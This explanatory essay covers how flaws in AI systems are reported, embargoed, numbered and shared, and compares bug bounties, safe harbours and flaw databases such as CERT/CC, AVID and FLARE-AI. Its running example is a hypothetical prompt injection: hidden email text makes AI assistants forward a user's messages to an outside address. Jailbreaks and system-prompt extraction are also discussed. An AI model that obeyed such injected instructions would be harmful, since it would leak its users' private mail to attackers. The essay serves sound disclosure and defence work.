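# Shared Databases of AI Flaws and the Line Between Ethical Hackers and Attackers

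## How security flaws are found, reported and published

People outside AI companies regularly find flaws in AI systems. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that violates a safety, security or other use policy, and a vulnerability is a flaw that someone with bad intent could exploit. It is often unclear whom to tell about a flaw, so researchers and security bodies have begun to build flaw databases, which are shared stores or channels that carry a report to more than one organisation. People who look for flaws also run a legal risk, since finding a weakness can involve the same steps as exploiting one.

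Software security faced both difficulties long before AI did. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, has managed reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988 and describes its method in the *CERT Guide to CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure). Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, and the public learns of it after a fix or an agreed delay. The delay exists because an announcement reaches defenders and attackers at the same time, and attackers gain more from it until a fix exists. Keeping a flaw secret permanently also puts users at risk, because someone else can find it and users cannot guard against a danger they do not know about.

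### A student and three assistants

In a hypothetical case, a student uses an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can send messages on the user's behalf. She discovers that certain text in an email, hidden from human readers, makes the assistant forward the user's messages to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against its user's wishes. She then finds that the same email works on assistants from two other companies.

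CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists five main roles in handling a discovered flaw: finder, reporter, vendor, deployer and coordinator. The table combines finder and reporter, since one person usually does both jobs, and adds the databases, the public and the attacker.

| Party | What it does | In the student's case |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Discovers the flaw and usually reports it | The student |
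| Developer (CERT/CC's "vendor") | Makes or maintains the product, checks the report, prepares a fix | The three AI companies |
| Deployer | Runs the product and installs the fix | A firm that gives the assistant to its staff |
| Coordinator | Passes the report to all affected developers and manages the timing | CERT/CC or a similar body |
| Database | Holds records that many organisations can consult | The public list of known vulnerabilities |
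| Public | Learns of the flaw at publication | Everyone who uses the assistants |
| Attacker | Looks for the same flaw, or for news of it | Anyone who wants to read other people's mail |

One organisation can hold several roles. A cloud company may both make and deploy a product, and CERT/CC has at one time or another acted in all five of the roles it defines. The software industry association BSA counts recognised bug bounty providers as coordinators.

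### From discovery to publication

The student's first difficulty is finding out where to send her report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Even experienced AI researchers had trouble working out where a report belonged, and developers often kept two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Several researchers asked the team where to report flaws that affected more than one developer. They often had to report to several places, each with its own form, because organisations that receive a report do not pass it on by default. These findings come from conversations and a comparison of forms, so they do not show how many reports go astray. The student faces the same problem, with three companies to notify and no common channel between them.

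She could instead go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which accepts a single report and contacts the developers itself. This helps most when the finder has looked at only one product. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, points out in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who spots a problem in one model does not usually check whether other companies' products share it. The student did check, so her report is more useful than most.

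Whoever receives the report then tries to confirm it. Some reports lack the details an engineer needs to reproduce the problem, and others describe something the developer already knows about. CERT/CC may decline a valid report because its staff have no time or the flaw is minor. After confirming a flaw, the developer still has to rank the repair against its engineers' other work.

Meanwhile, the parties keep the flaw from the public for an agreed period called the embargo. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it normally lasts 45 days, after which CERT/CC publishes the flaw even if no fix exists. CERT/CC will negotiate a shorter period if attackers are already using the flaw, or a longer one if the repair requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. The policy of the same name from the security company VulnCheck gives developers 120 days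 with no extensions, but only 7 days if the company determines that attackers are exploiting the flaw. CERT/CC says 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and that it has seen researchers with no responsible channel publish flaws to force developers to act. The 45-day figure is a reasonable judgement based on this experience, but nobody derived it from a measurement of harm.

During an embargo, before a flaw is published, CERT/CC generally shares the information with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution. That can include developers whose products are not vulnerable, outside experts, CERT/CC's sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. CERT/CC warns in its guide that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join and as the embargo lengthens. It regards the person who reported the flaw as the owner of the information,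 free to publish it at any time, even during the embargo.

During this period the developer prepares a fix, or at least a workaround, and CERT/CC helps test it if necessary. Where possible, they then share it privately with downstream vendors, the companies whose products depend on the faulty one. If the developer never answers, CERT/CC tries to warn those vendors itself, sends the developer a reminder and publishes the flaw anyway.

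Before publication, a vulnerability usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The international CVE programme gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, so that a developer in one country and a hospital in another know they are discussing the same one. CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many of them are developers numbering vulnerabilities in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, the authority closest to the product has the first chance to assign a number. If the vulnerability is already public and that authority refuses or does not respond for 72 hours, a body higher in the programme must decide whether the vulnerability is real and, if so, have someone else number it. If the developer is not a numbering authority and will not request a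 number, or cannot be reached, the finder can request one directly from MITRE, the nonprofit that serves as the programme's secretariat.

Under these rules, numbering authorities may not decide a case solely because the product uses artificial intelligence. They must issue a single number when several products share the same vulnerable code, and should issue separate numbers when the products do not share it or when the authority cannot tell. The student's discovery might become one entry or three, depending on how the companies built their assistants, which she cannot see from outside.

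O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, reported that some vulnerabilities get a CVE number almost at once and others only after weeks or months. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reported that more than 67,000 vulnerabilities had been published by 18 September 2026 and gave a projection of 96,000 for the year.

One to two weeks before the agreed date, CERT/CC typically sends its draft notice to the developer and the finder for comment. On that date, CERT/CC, the developer and the finder may each publish an account. If the developer disputes CERT/CC's assessment, CERT/CC also posts the developer's statement. The numbering authority must add the full record to the CVE list within 72 hours of disclosing the number, and the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US government, then publishes its own entry. Attackers can also read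 the notice and look for deployers who have not yet installed the fix.

### Bug bounties and safe harbours

Companies give people a reason to report flaws through bug bounties, which reward reports of vulnerabilities made under published rules. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs one for security vulnerabilities. In March 2026 it opened a second for abuse and safety problems that pose a meaningful risk even if they do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Newcomers can easily miss the limits these programmes set. Longpre and colleagues found that Google recognises four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme.

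A safe harbour is a promise or rule that good-faith testers who meet set conditions will not face a lawsuit, a ban or prosecution. *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*, the site of a nonprofit that drafts model disclosure policies, explains that such promises exist because most anti-hacking laws are older than the idea of hacking for good, and companies have used those laws to suppress honest research. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, defines a safe harbour as an organisation's statement that it authorises good-faith research and will not take legal action over it. In January 2026, HackerOne announced a version for testing AI systems (HackerOne, 2026).

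Such a statement covers only the organisation that makes it. If only the first of the student's three companies has adopted one, the same email is authorised research at that company and possibly an offence at the other two. A company's promise not to sue also does not, by itself, prevent a public prosecutor from bringing charges.

### White hats, grey hats and thieves

Hackers classify themselves by hat color, after the heroes and villains of Western films. A white hat, or ethical hacker, looks for weaknesses with the owner's consent. A black hat breaks in for gain or malice. A grey hat means well but sometimes works without permission. IBM's *What is ethical hacking?* says that ethical hackers have the company's permission, do no damage, steal no data, and share their findings only with the company. These conditions fit hired testers well but independent finders badly, because independent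 finders often have no prior arrangement with anyone and coordinated disclosure ends in publication.

Ethical hackers and attackers can use the same technique. Suppose the student sent her email to a mailbox she had opened for the test, so that the assistant leaked only her own messages. A thief who sent the identical email to a stranger would receive the stranger's correspondence, and an engineer who examined only the email could not tell the two senders apart. Now suppose the student, wanting to be sure, sent it to a classmate's account without asking, saw one private message arrive, deleted it and reported the flaw that evening. Like the thief, she obtained someone else's correspondence without permission, but she did it to confirm the flaw and stopped after one message.

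A request for money can also make an honest finder harder to tell from an attacker. Criminals sometimes break into a company's network and demand payment for explaining how they did it, which security specialists call bug poaching. An honest finder hoping for a reward may send much the same message. In October 2022, three students at the University of Malta found vulnerabilities in FreeHour, the country's largest student app. One of them changed the app to demonstrate the problem, took a screenshot and reversed the change. The students emailed their findings to the founder and asked for a reward, and the founder went to the police. In March 2025 the students were charged with unauthorised access, and a lecturer who had proofread their email was charged with complicity, according to The Malta Independent's *Cabinet recommends presidential pardon for students, lecturer charged with hacking*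 (2025).

The Malta Chamber of Scientists (2024) had already argued that the group's good faith was obvious, because they alerted the company when they could have exploited the flaws or made them public. That is strong evidence of their purpose, but it doesn't settle whether a good purpose excuses altering somebody else's system, even briefly, and no court ruled on that question. The government acknowledged that Malta had no law or policy on finding vulnerabilities at the time, and the president pardoned all four in July 2025 (The Malta Independent, *Students, lecturer accused of ethical hacking granted presidential pardon*, 2025). The opposition Nationalist Party welcomed the pardon but said the government should have changed the law first, so that the case never reached court.

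### Two policy questions and where they meet

The student's discovery raises two policy questions. The first is who may file reports in a shared database and who may read them. If many people could read the reports, all three companies, and every firm that has deployed their assistants, could act on a single report. But each additional reader could leak the report, which would be as useful to a mail thief as to an engineer. The second question is who may lawfully test an AI system, and whether that should depend on the tester's permission, purpose, conduct or professional status.

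A report that proves a flaw also records what its author did to find it. *A "Grey Hat" Guide*, from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes the resulting dilemma. A researcher who may have broken the law can report the flaw and risk a lawsuit or a criminal investigation, or keep quiet and leave the flaw in place. Among other options, the guide suggests that she repeat the discovery on equipment she owns and report only the repetition, or describe the flaw in general terms without saying how she found it. EFF does not regard either as a full solution, and the second may leave the developer with too little information to fix the flaw. If the student had used her classmate's account, she would have reason to file a vague report like this.

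CERT/CC advises everyone who handles disclosures to "presume benevolence", because someone who takes the trouble to report a problem probably wants it fixed. This advice does not bind prosecutors. CERT/CC also forwards the reporter's name and contact details to the affected developers unless the reporter asks it not to, and Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 reporting systems they examined allowed anonymous reports. Some researchers have considered reporting through conference organisers or vulnerability brokers to conceal their identity, but EFF warns that these intermediaries have no legal privilege to withhold it if a court considers it relevant. The operator of a flaw database would probably be in the same position.

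## What counts as a flaw in an AI system

Anyone who runs a flaw database has to decide which reports belong in it. A report may describe a flaw, a vulnerability, a hazard or an incident, and these terms overlap. "Flaw" is the broadest term and applies whether or not anyone has been harmed. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, which is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

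Longpre and colleagues give "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same definition, but safety engineers use the first term and security specialists the second. In practice, the difference is whether harm requires an attacker. A chatbot that invents medicine doses is a hazard because a patient could be harmed by following its advice even if nobody intended harm. The student's email exposes a vulnerability because the assistant leaks information only when someone sends it a message written to cause the leak.

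| Case | What it is | Has an incident occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's email makes an assistant forward messages from a mailbox she opened for the test | Vulnerability | No |
| She sends the same email to a classmate without asking and receives a private message | Vulnerability | Yes, a small one |
| A chatbot invents a medicine dose | Hazard | Yes, if a patient takes it and falls ill |
| A hiring tool, sold as unbiased, scores one group of applicants lower | Hazard | Yes, once an employer relies on the scores |
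| A spam filter lets one junk email through, within its stated error rate | Not a flaw | No |

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that people expect a machine-learning model to make some mistakes, and uses a spam filter as an example. A developer learns almost nothing from a report of one missed email. A method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting and would count as a vulnerability.

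Specialists disagree on whether a test can be an incident. Longpre and colleagues' definition requires a real-world event, which excludes the student's experiment on her own mailbox. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, uses a cybersecurity definition that includes occurrences that only potentially endanger a system, and it counts what testers discover in security exercises. It also restricts the term to attacks, which excludes the hiring tool. One database could therefore count the student's test as an AI incident and omit the rejected applicants, while another did the reverse.

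### Ordinary bugs in AI software

The CVE programme developed around conventional software. Its definition, as quoted by Cattell and colleagues, covers a problem in software, firmware, hardware or a service that results from an exploitable weakness and damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means somebody can read or change what they should not, or stop the system working.

Many bugs in AI products easily meet this definition. AI applications use ChromaDB, an open-source database, to store material for later searching. NIST's *CVE-2026-45829 Detail* (2026), an entry in the National Vulnerability Database, describes a bug in versions 1.0.0 and later of its Python project. An attacker without an account can run code on the server by sending a request that names a model repository the attacker controls and turns on trust_remote_code, a setting that lets code supplied with a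 model run. HiddenLayer, the security company that assigned the CVE number, classed the bug as code injection and scored it 10.0 out of 10. The attack works over a network, needs no help from a user, and lets the attacker read, alter or shut down what is on the server.

This attack works even if every model behaves as intended. An engineer who repeats the request should get the same result each time, and a company can check its version number to see whether it is affected. HiddenLayer could also specify the repair, which according to SecurityWeek would require the developers to move the login check ahead of the step that loads the configuration and strip certain entries from incoming requests. However, version 1.5.8 still contained the bug, which an independent researcher known as Azraelxuemo told SecurityWeek they had reported in November 2025 without getting a response.

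Prompt injection can receive a CVE number too, if it affects a product with identifiable versions. A record on the site of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, covers prompt injection in GitLab, a platform for software developers. The affected releases include all those from 16.0 up to, but not including, 17.6.5. The record assigns the bug to a weakness class specific to programs that pass untrusted text to a language model without neutralising it. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those involving attacks on AI itself. The ChromaDB bug would fall into the second group and the GitLab bug into the third. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, record its AI working group's view that most issues arise in applications of models, not in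 the models themselves.

When the weakness does lie in a model, it is harder to predict whether it will receive a CVE number. Cattell and colleagues compare two security products that relied on machine learning. Attackers could build a copy of Proofpoint's model by collecting the scores it gave to many examples, and this weakness received a number. A security firm found a way around Cylance's malware detector, and CERT/CC published a note about it, but it never received a number. Nothing in the CVE definition obviously explains the difference.

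### Why model behaviour is harder to record

An engineer who exactly follows a report about a language model may see nothing wrong, since the same input can produce different answers. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that after a failed attempt, staff cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, an engineer who tries 20 times has an 18% chance of seeing it, and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance. A flaw this rare can still be useful to an attacker, since a thief who sends the student's email to 10,000 mailboxes would read the mail of about 100 people.

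Google received more than 140 reports on its generative AI products in the programme's first year, and its product teams acted on about one in six, close to the rate for its other bounty programmes. AI reports could therefore still be useful despite variable results. But Google had already excluded the kinds of report it expected to be hardest to assess, so this rate is not evidence of how those would have fared.

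Flaws in a model's behaviour can also be harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. The ChromaDB developers need to change a few lines of code, but Cattell and colleagues note that a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour may have to retrain it, alter its architecture or redefine its purpose. Bieringer and colleagues add that attackers often have dozens or even hundreds of ways to construct an input with the same effect, so a defence against one may leave the others working. These difficulties weaken the case for an embargo, which rests on the expectation that a fix will arrive.

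Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which they call disclosure datasets. Developers could use each batch to harden their next version and restrict access to their systems in the meantime. Batches suit jailbreaks, the inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, because each is one of a great many. They suit the student's email less well, since thieves could be using it while the three companies wait for the next release. Ordinary embargoes can still work for model behaviour. When researchers discovered a prompt that made ChatGPT repeat its training data word for word, they told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days.

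A company can look up which version of ChromaDB it runs, but most chatbot users cannot see which version of the model answered them. Cattell and colleagues point out that developers run most consumer models on their own servers, so outsiders cannot reproduce a problem after the developer fixes it. Google's staff have also seen a problem disappear and then return as the company changed a model's tuning. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter reached it and, because laws differ between places, where the reporter was. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families and versions, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but none for these other details.

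Flaws also carry over from one developer's model to another's. Bieringer and colleagues observe that known types of attack, such as manipulating a model's input or corrupting its training data, work against almost any model. They conclude that there is little point in recording that a given model is susceptible, and that databases should instead record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit and how. That is sensible for broad types of attack, but a specific, working example like the student's email is still worth recording, because all three companies would want to see it before a thief finds it. The CVE rules offer the student little help, because they group products by shared code. The three assistants may have no code in common and share only the tendency of language models to follow instructions in whatever text they read.

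The same behaviour can be dangerous in one product and trivial in another. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes a vision system confuse red with green, which could be catastrophic in a self-driving car but matters little at a supermarket checkout that recognises apples. Readers therefore cannot judge how serious a flaw is from a record that names only the model.

Some flaw reports depend on disputed standards. People generally agree that a stranger shouldn't be able to run code on someone else's server, but they disagree about what a fair moderation system would remove. A system may take down more posts from one political group because it is biased, or because members of that group break the rules more often. A reporter who shows 50 unfair removals may have picked them from thousands of fair ones. The developer can also dismiss a sound report by citing internal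 statistics that outsiders cannot check. Cattell and colleagues accept that observers may sometimes have no way to tell a legitimate report of bias from a biased report.

### What bug bounties accept

Companies that pay for reports have had to write rules to handle these difficulties. OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacks on AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around its account controls. An attack in which an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. A flaw that just meets this threshold has a 97% chance of appearing within five tries, so engineers can verify reports quickly. But the rule excludes an email that works only 1% of the time, which would still rob about 100 people if sent to 10,000.

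OpenAI's bounty program excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. The company periodically runs private campaigns on jailbreaks with more serious consequences, including biological risks. A flaw outside its listed categories may still earn a reward if it leads directly to user harm and OpenAI can take "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Payment for these flaws therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI can fix them, which would not matter under a definition based on harm alone.

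Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered its AI products until October 2025, divided prompt attacks into four categories. Google accepted hidden prompt injections that change something in a victim's account, injections into tools whose responses directly affect users, and attacks that extract a model's initial instructions, if those contain sensitive information. It rejected the fourth category, in which users make a model produce false or forbidden content in their own session. Google's staff explained that such jailbreaks usually affect only the person who wrote them, that there may be infinitely many, and that it is hard to tell whether two are the same, which matters because only the first reporter gets paid.

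In October 2025 Google moved AI reports to a dedicated programme. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to send complaints about content through each product's feedback function, which records the model version and the user's context. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections and jailbreaks among the exclusions. Yet Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data. Google now in effect judges a report by what happened to the victim rather than by the attacker's technique, so the student's email would probably still qualify, because it leaks private messages.

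Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found a similar preference across the industry. They took 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and searched bounty platforms, company websites and search engines for each company's disclosure policy. They found no channel for reports, not even a contact address, for 96 companies (36%). Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Two of the researchers independently classified 100 sample passages from these policies and agreed closely, and one of them then classified the rest. The table shows how many times policies accepted or excluded some of the most common kinds of flaw.

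| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of system security, such as access to other customers' data | 29 | 3 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small, and a single policy change would noticeably shift some of the proportions. Eight companies said they exclude these reports for lack of demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, five because of poor reproducibility, and two because a patch was impossible. Companies thus exclude these reports more because they do not regard the behaviour as a security problem than because of technical difficulties.

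A policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has no AI clause in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of companies that make models mentioned AI vulnerabilities, compared with 17% of other companies. Their data end in August 2025, before Google and OpenAI opened their new bounty programmes, and leave out the terms of private programmes, which they could not see. The gap matters to people who find flaws because a company that builds its product on another company's model may be unable to fix what they report. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use.

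### Broad and narrow scope

Rules that suit a bounty program exclude many complaints about AI systems. Piao and colleagues compared the companies' policies with about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on news reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. Journalists notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a quiet data theft, so the database probably exaggerates the share of content problems. The mismatch is still too large for news coverage alone to explain.

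Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer has stated for the system. The developer would state these in an extended model card, along with how well the system should perform and which known problems the developer will not fix within a year. A reporter would submit sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer would check that the samples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour breaches the card. If the developer rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel with access to confidential evidence. If the report was accepted, the reporting system would keep the samples and periodically retest the model on them, since retraining can bring an old flaw back.

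Under this scheme, the applicants whom the hiring tool marked down would have somewhere to take their evidence if the card promised equal treatment. This condition is the scheme's main weakness, because the developer writes the standard by which its model is judged. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 model with the sparse one for a model that Mistral, a French company, intended as a base for others to build on. A longer card gives people more grounds to report flaws, so a developer who dislikes complaints has a reason to promise less. To counter this, the scheme would cover any sufficiently common use of a model, even one its card left out. The proposal does not define how common a use must be, and the panel would still have to rule on disputes about bias and political speech.

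A narrower database would accept only security breaches. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, argues in its security guidance that a model is "behaving as expected" when an attacker extracts examples it memorised in training, so the surrounding system should provide the protection. A report based on this view would name a product and a breach, and an engineer could act on it quickly. Bieringer and colleagues want a separate process for AI security for a different reason. They argue that forms designed to record harm omit information defenders need. Draft standards for reporting AI incidents build on a format from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The format's 29 fields cover matters such as who was harmed and how, but none covers the attacker or the attacker's methods.

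A database limited to security flaws would miss jailbreaks as well as bias complaints. Google's argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session fails when the user wants help with a biological weapon, because the potential victims are other people. OpenAI's private campaigns on biological risks are also hard to reconcile with the idea that jailbreaks harm nobody else. When users report a jailbreak through a feedback button, only one company receives the report, though the same jailbreak may work on its competitors' models.

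A bounty has to be narrow because each accepted report can cost money. A database does not pay finders, so it can accept far more, but its operators must handle different reports differently. Publishing evidence about the hiring tool immediately would help applicants and give attackers little, whereas publishing the student's email would help thieves. Longpre and colleagues chose the broad option for their reporting system, FLARE-AI, which accepts all four kinds of report and asks a few questions at the start to sort them.

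## How shared databases of AI flaws are designed

The operator of a shared database must decide which reports to accept, who may file them, who may read them, who checks them and how much to publish. Operators use four main designs. Anyone can search a public catalogue, such as the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) or the AI Incident Database. A members-only exchange passes reports among organisations that its operator has admitted, and MITRE runs one for attacks and accidents involving AI. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, handles each report privately during the embargo and then publishes the flaw. A router, such as FLARE-AI, helps the finder write one report and sends copies to the recipients she picks, without keeping a copy itself.

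| Design | Who files | Who reads | Who checks | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public catalogue (AVID, AI Incident Database) | Anyone | Everyone | The catalogue's curators | Every accepted record |
| Members-only exchange (MITRE) | Anyone | Organisations that MITRE has admitted | MITRE | Nothing directly |
| Coordinator (CERT/CC) | Anyone | Affected developers and others CERT/CC trusts, then everyone | CERT/CC and the developers | A notice, usually with a CVE number |
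| Router (FLARE-AI) | Anyone | Recipients the reporter chooses | Each recipient, separately | Whatever the reporter or a recipient publishes |

### Public catalogues

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Anyone can submit a report, and people review each one, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) by McGregor, who directs the nonprofit behind the database. The reports are mainly news articles, and editors group those about the same event under one incident number. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a collection of more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, and editors had added 148 of those incidents since the start of May.

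This growth doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous. McGregor uses the example of driverless cars, which are getting safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road. A catalogue could therefore record more crashes every year.

Under the AI Incident Database's editorial guide, editors check that a record's title, author, date and text match the published source. The record must also concern a specific event in which the harm would not have happened without the AI system. Editors record publicly documented allegations without trying to settle every claim. An employer could learn from the database that journalists had accused a hiring tool of bias, but an engineer often would not find the inputs needed to reproduce the problem.

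The student's email fits this catalogue poorly because the database's definition of an incident requires an alleged harm or near harm, as McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. Two years after the launch, the editors had a backlog of what they called issues, many of which were reports of risks that had not yet hurt anyone. The student's test on her own mailbox would be an issue. If a thief used the same email on a stranger and a newspaper covered it, the theft would be an incident.

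AVID has a more technical focus. It used to cover every kind of machine-learning system, but Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes a 2026 rebuild that narrowed it to general-purpose AI. This includes models anyone can download, commercial assistants, tools developers build with, and finished applications such as agents. The operators added 277 reports and kept older records as legacy entries. The student's three assistants fall within the new scope, but a hiring tool with a model built only to score applicants probably does not.

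Many of the new reports originated elsewhere, including in published CVE entries, results from automated tools that test language models, and failures reported by security companies. AVID's software can also import entries from the National Vulnerability Database. One of the new reports describes a prompt injection in GPT Academic that let an attacker run code. Since anyone can read AVID, it suits flaws that are already public or fixed. If the student filed there during the embargo, thieves could read her report.

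The rebuild also changed how AVID classifies its records. The operators file every new entry as a "report" and have stopped adding "vulnerabilities" for now, because specialists have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. This avoids settling the definition too early, but readers probably have to work out for themselves which reports describe the same underlying weakness.

AVID used to classify every record by its own scheme of security, ethics and performance. Organisations can now apply other classifications to the same records, including their own. For example, a security team can sort the records by severity score, while a policy team can sort them by regulatory category.

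### Members-only exchanges

MITRE opened its AI Incident Sharing initiative in autumn 2024. Anyone could submit an incident through a public website, and MITRE would then consider the submitter's organisation for membership (MITRE, 2024). Members receive anonymised data on real attacks and accidents. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) write in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* that the reports build on STIX, an existing format for exchanging information about cyber threats. They wanted the reports to cover the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident.

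Anonymity gives a company that has been attacked more reason to describe the attack, since competitors should not be able to tell whose system failed. The student gains less because, although she can file a report, she doesn't belong to an organisation that MITRE could admit as a member, so she might never see what members know about the same weakness.

MITRE separately publishes ATLAS, an open knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 new case studies and a move to monthly releases. It gives no figures for the exchange's members or reports, which outsiders would need to judge whether the exchange works.

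AI developers also share information among themselves through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the largest developers. According to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its channel covers exploitable weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats to the models themselves, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Large developers can therefore tell each other about jailbreaks, which many bug bounties exclude, but outside finders can't use the channel to report them.

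In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) with stricter duties. Under the draft, members would have to report when an AI system breaches confidential information or gets into someone else's system without authorisation. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, file a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90 days.

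If one of the student's three companies belonged to SAFE and its assistant had leaked a customer's mail, the company would have to report the leak to the exchange. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." Independent researchers could take part, and government agencies could observe without controlling the exchange.

SAFE would offer companies no formal safe harbour, so a company could hand over a detailed record of its own failure with no promise that others wouldn't use it against the company. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But NVIDIA helped write the draft, and companies had not yet had to file anything, so his remark is weak evidence of how they will behave after an embarrassing incident.

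According to McGregor, one reason exchanges concentrate on security is that companies already cooperate against attackers, whereas a record of accidents could also become evidence in a product liability claim. A firm can present itself as the victim of a hack, but it has no attacker to blame when its chatbot invents a medicine dose. If McGregor is right, companies will voluntarily report fewer accidents than attacks, and the public will depend more on journalists and open catalogues to learn about accidents.

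### Coordinators

CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's products through an online platform called VINCE. Its specialists, including a team for AI security incidents, review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected developers if they think it is warranted. They can also issue CVE numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

In the student's case, CERT/CC could also contact companies whose assistants she never tested. But its reporting form covers only vulnerabilities, so applicants the hiring tool marked down would have to report it elsewhere.

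### Five problems with existing systems

The FLARE-AI study by Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Four belonged to AI developers and the rest to coordinators, government bodies, databases and other organisations. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organisations. AVID and the AI Incident Database published reports without coordinating, while MITRE's exchange coordinated without publishing them. Among the systems that accepted reports about any company, only CERT/CC's allowed anonymity, coordinated and published.

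The count of eight systems probably overstates how much organisations share reports. It includes systems whose operators have a process for sharing, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models may have the same flaw.

Longpre and colleagues identified five problems, the first of which is finding the right channel. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports, and even more did not know about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Some could not tell whether they could remain anonymous or what would happen after they filed a report.

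The second problem is scope and classification. One developer's reporting channels may overlap, and organisations sort harms into different categories, so a report written for one database doesn't fit easily into another.

The third problem is that forms omit details that recipients need. Developers and coordinators told the researchers that they need to know whether a finder has published a flaw, or is about to, to decide how urgent it is. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google's bounty programme collected this information.

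Fourth, the systems do not connect. Even organisations that share reports have no common format that software can read. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

The fifth is a lack of guidance on illegal material, especially child sexual abuse images, where keeping or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database provided such guidance.

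The researchers consulted 49 experts, including 14 academics and 9 employees of AI developers. Most of their organisations were in North America and Europe. The experts' comments are good evidence of what frustrates people who file and receive reports, but they cannot show how often frustration makes someone give up on reporting a flaw.

### Filing a report through FLARE-AI

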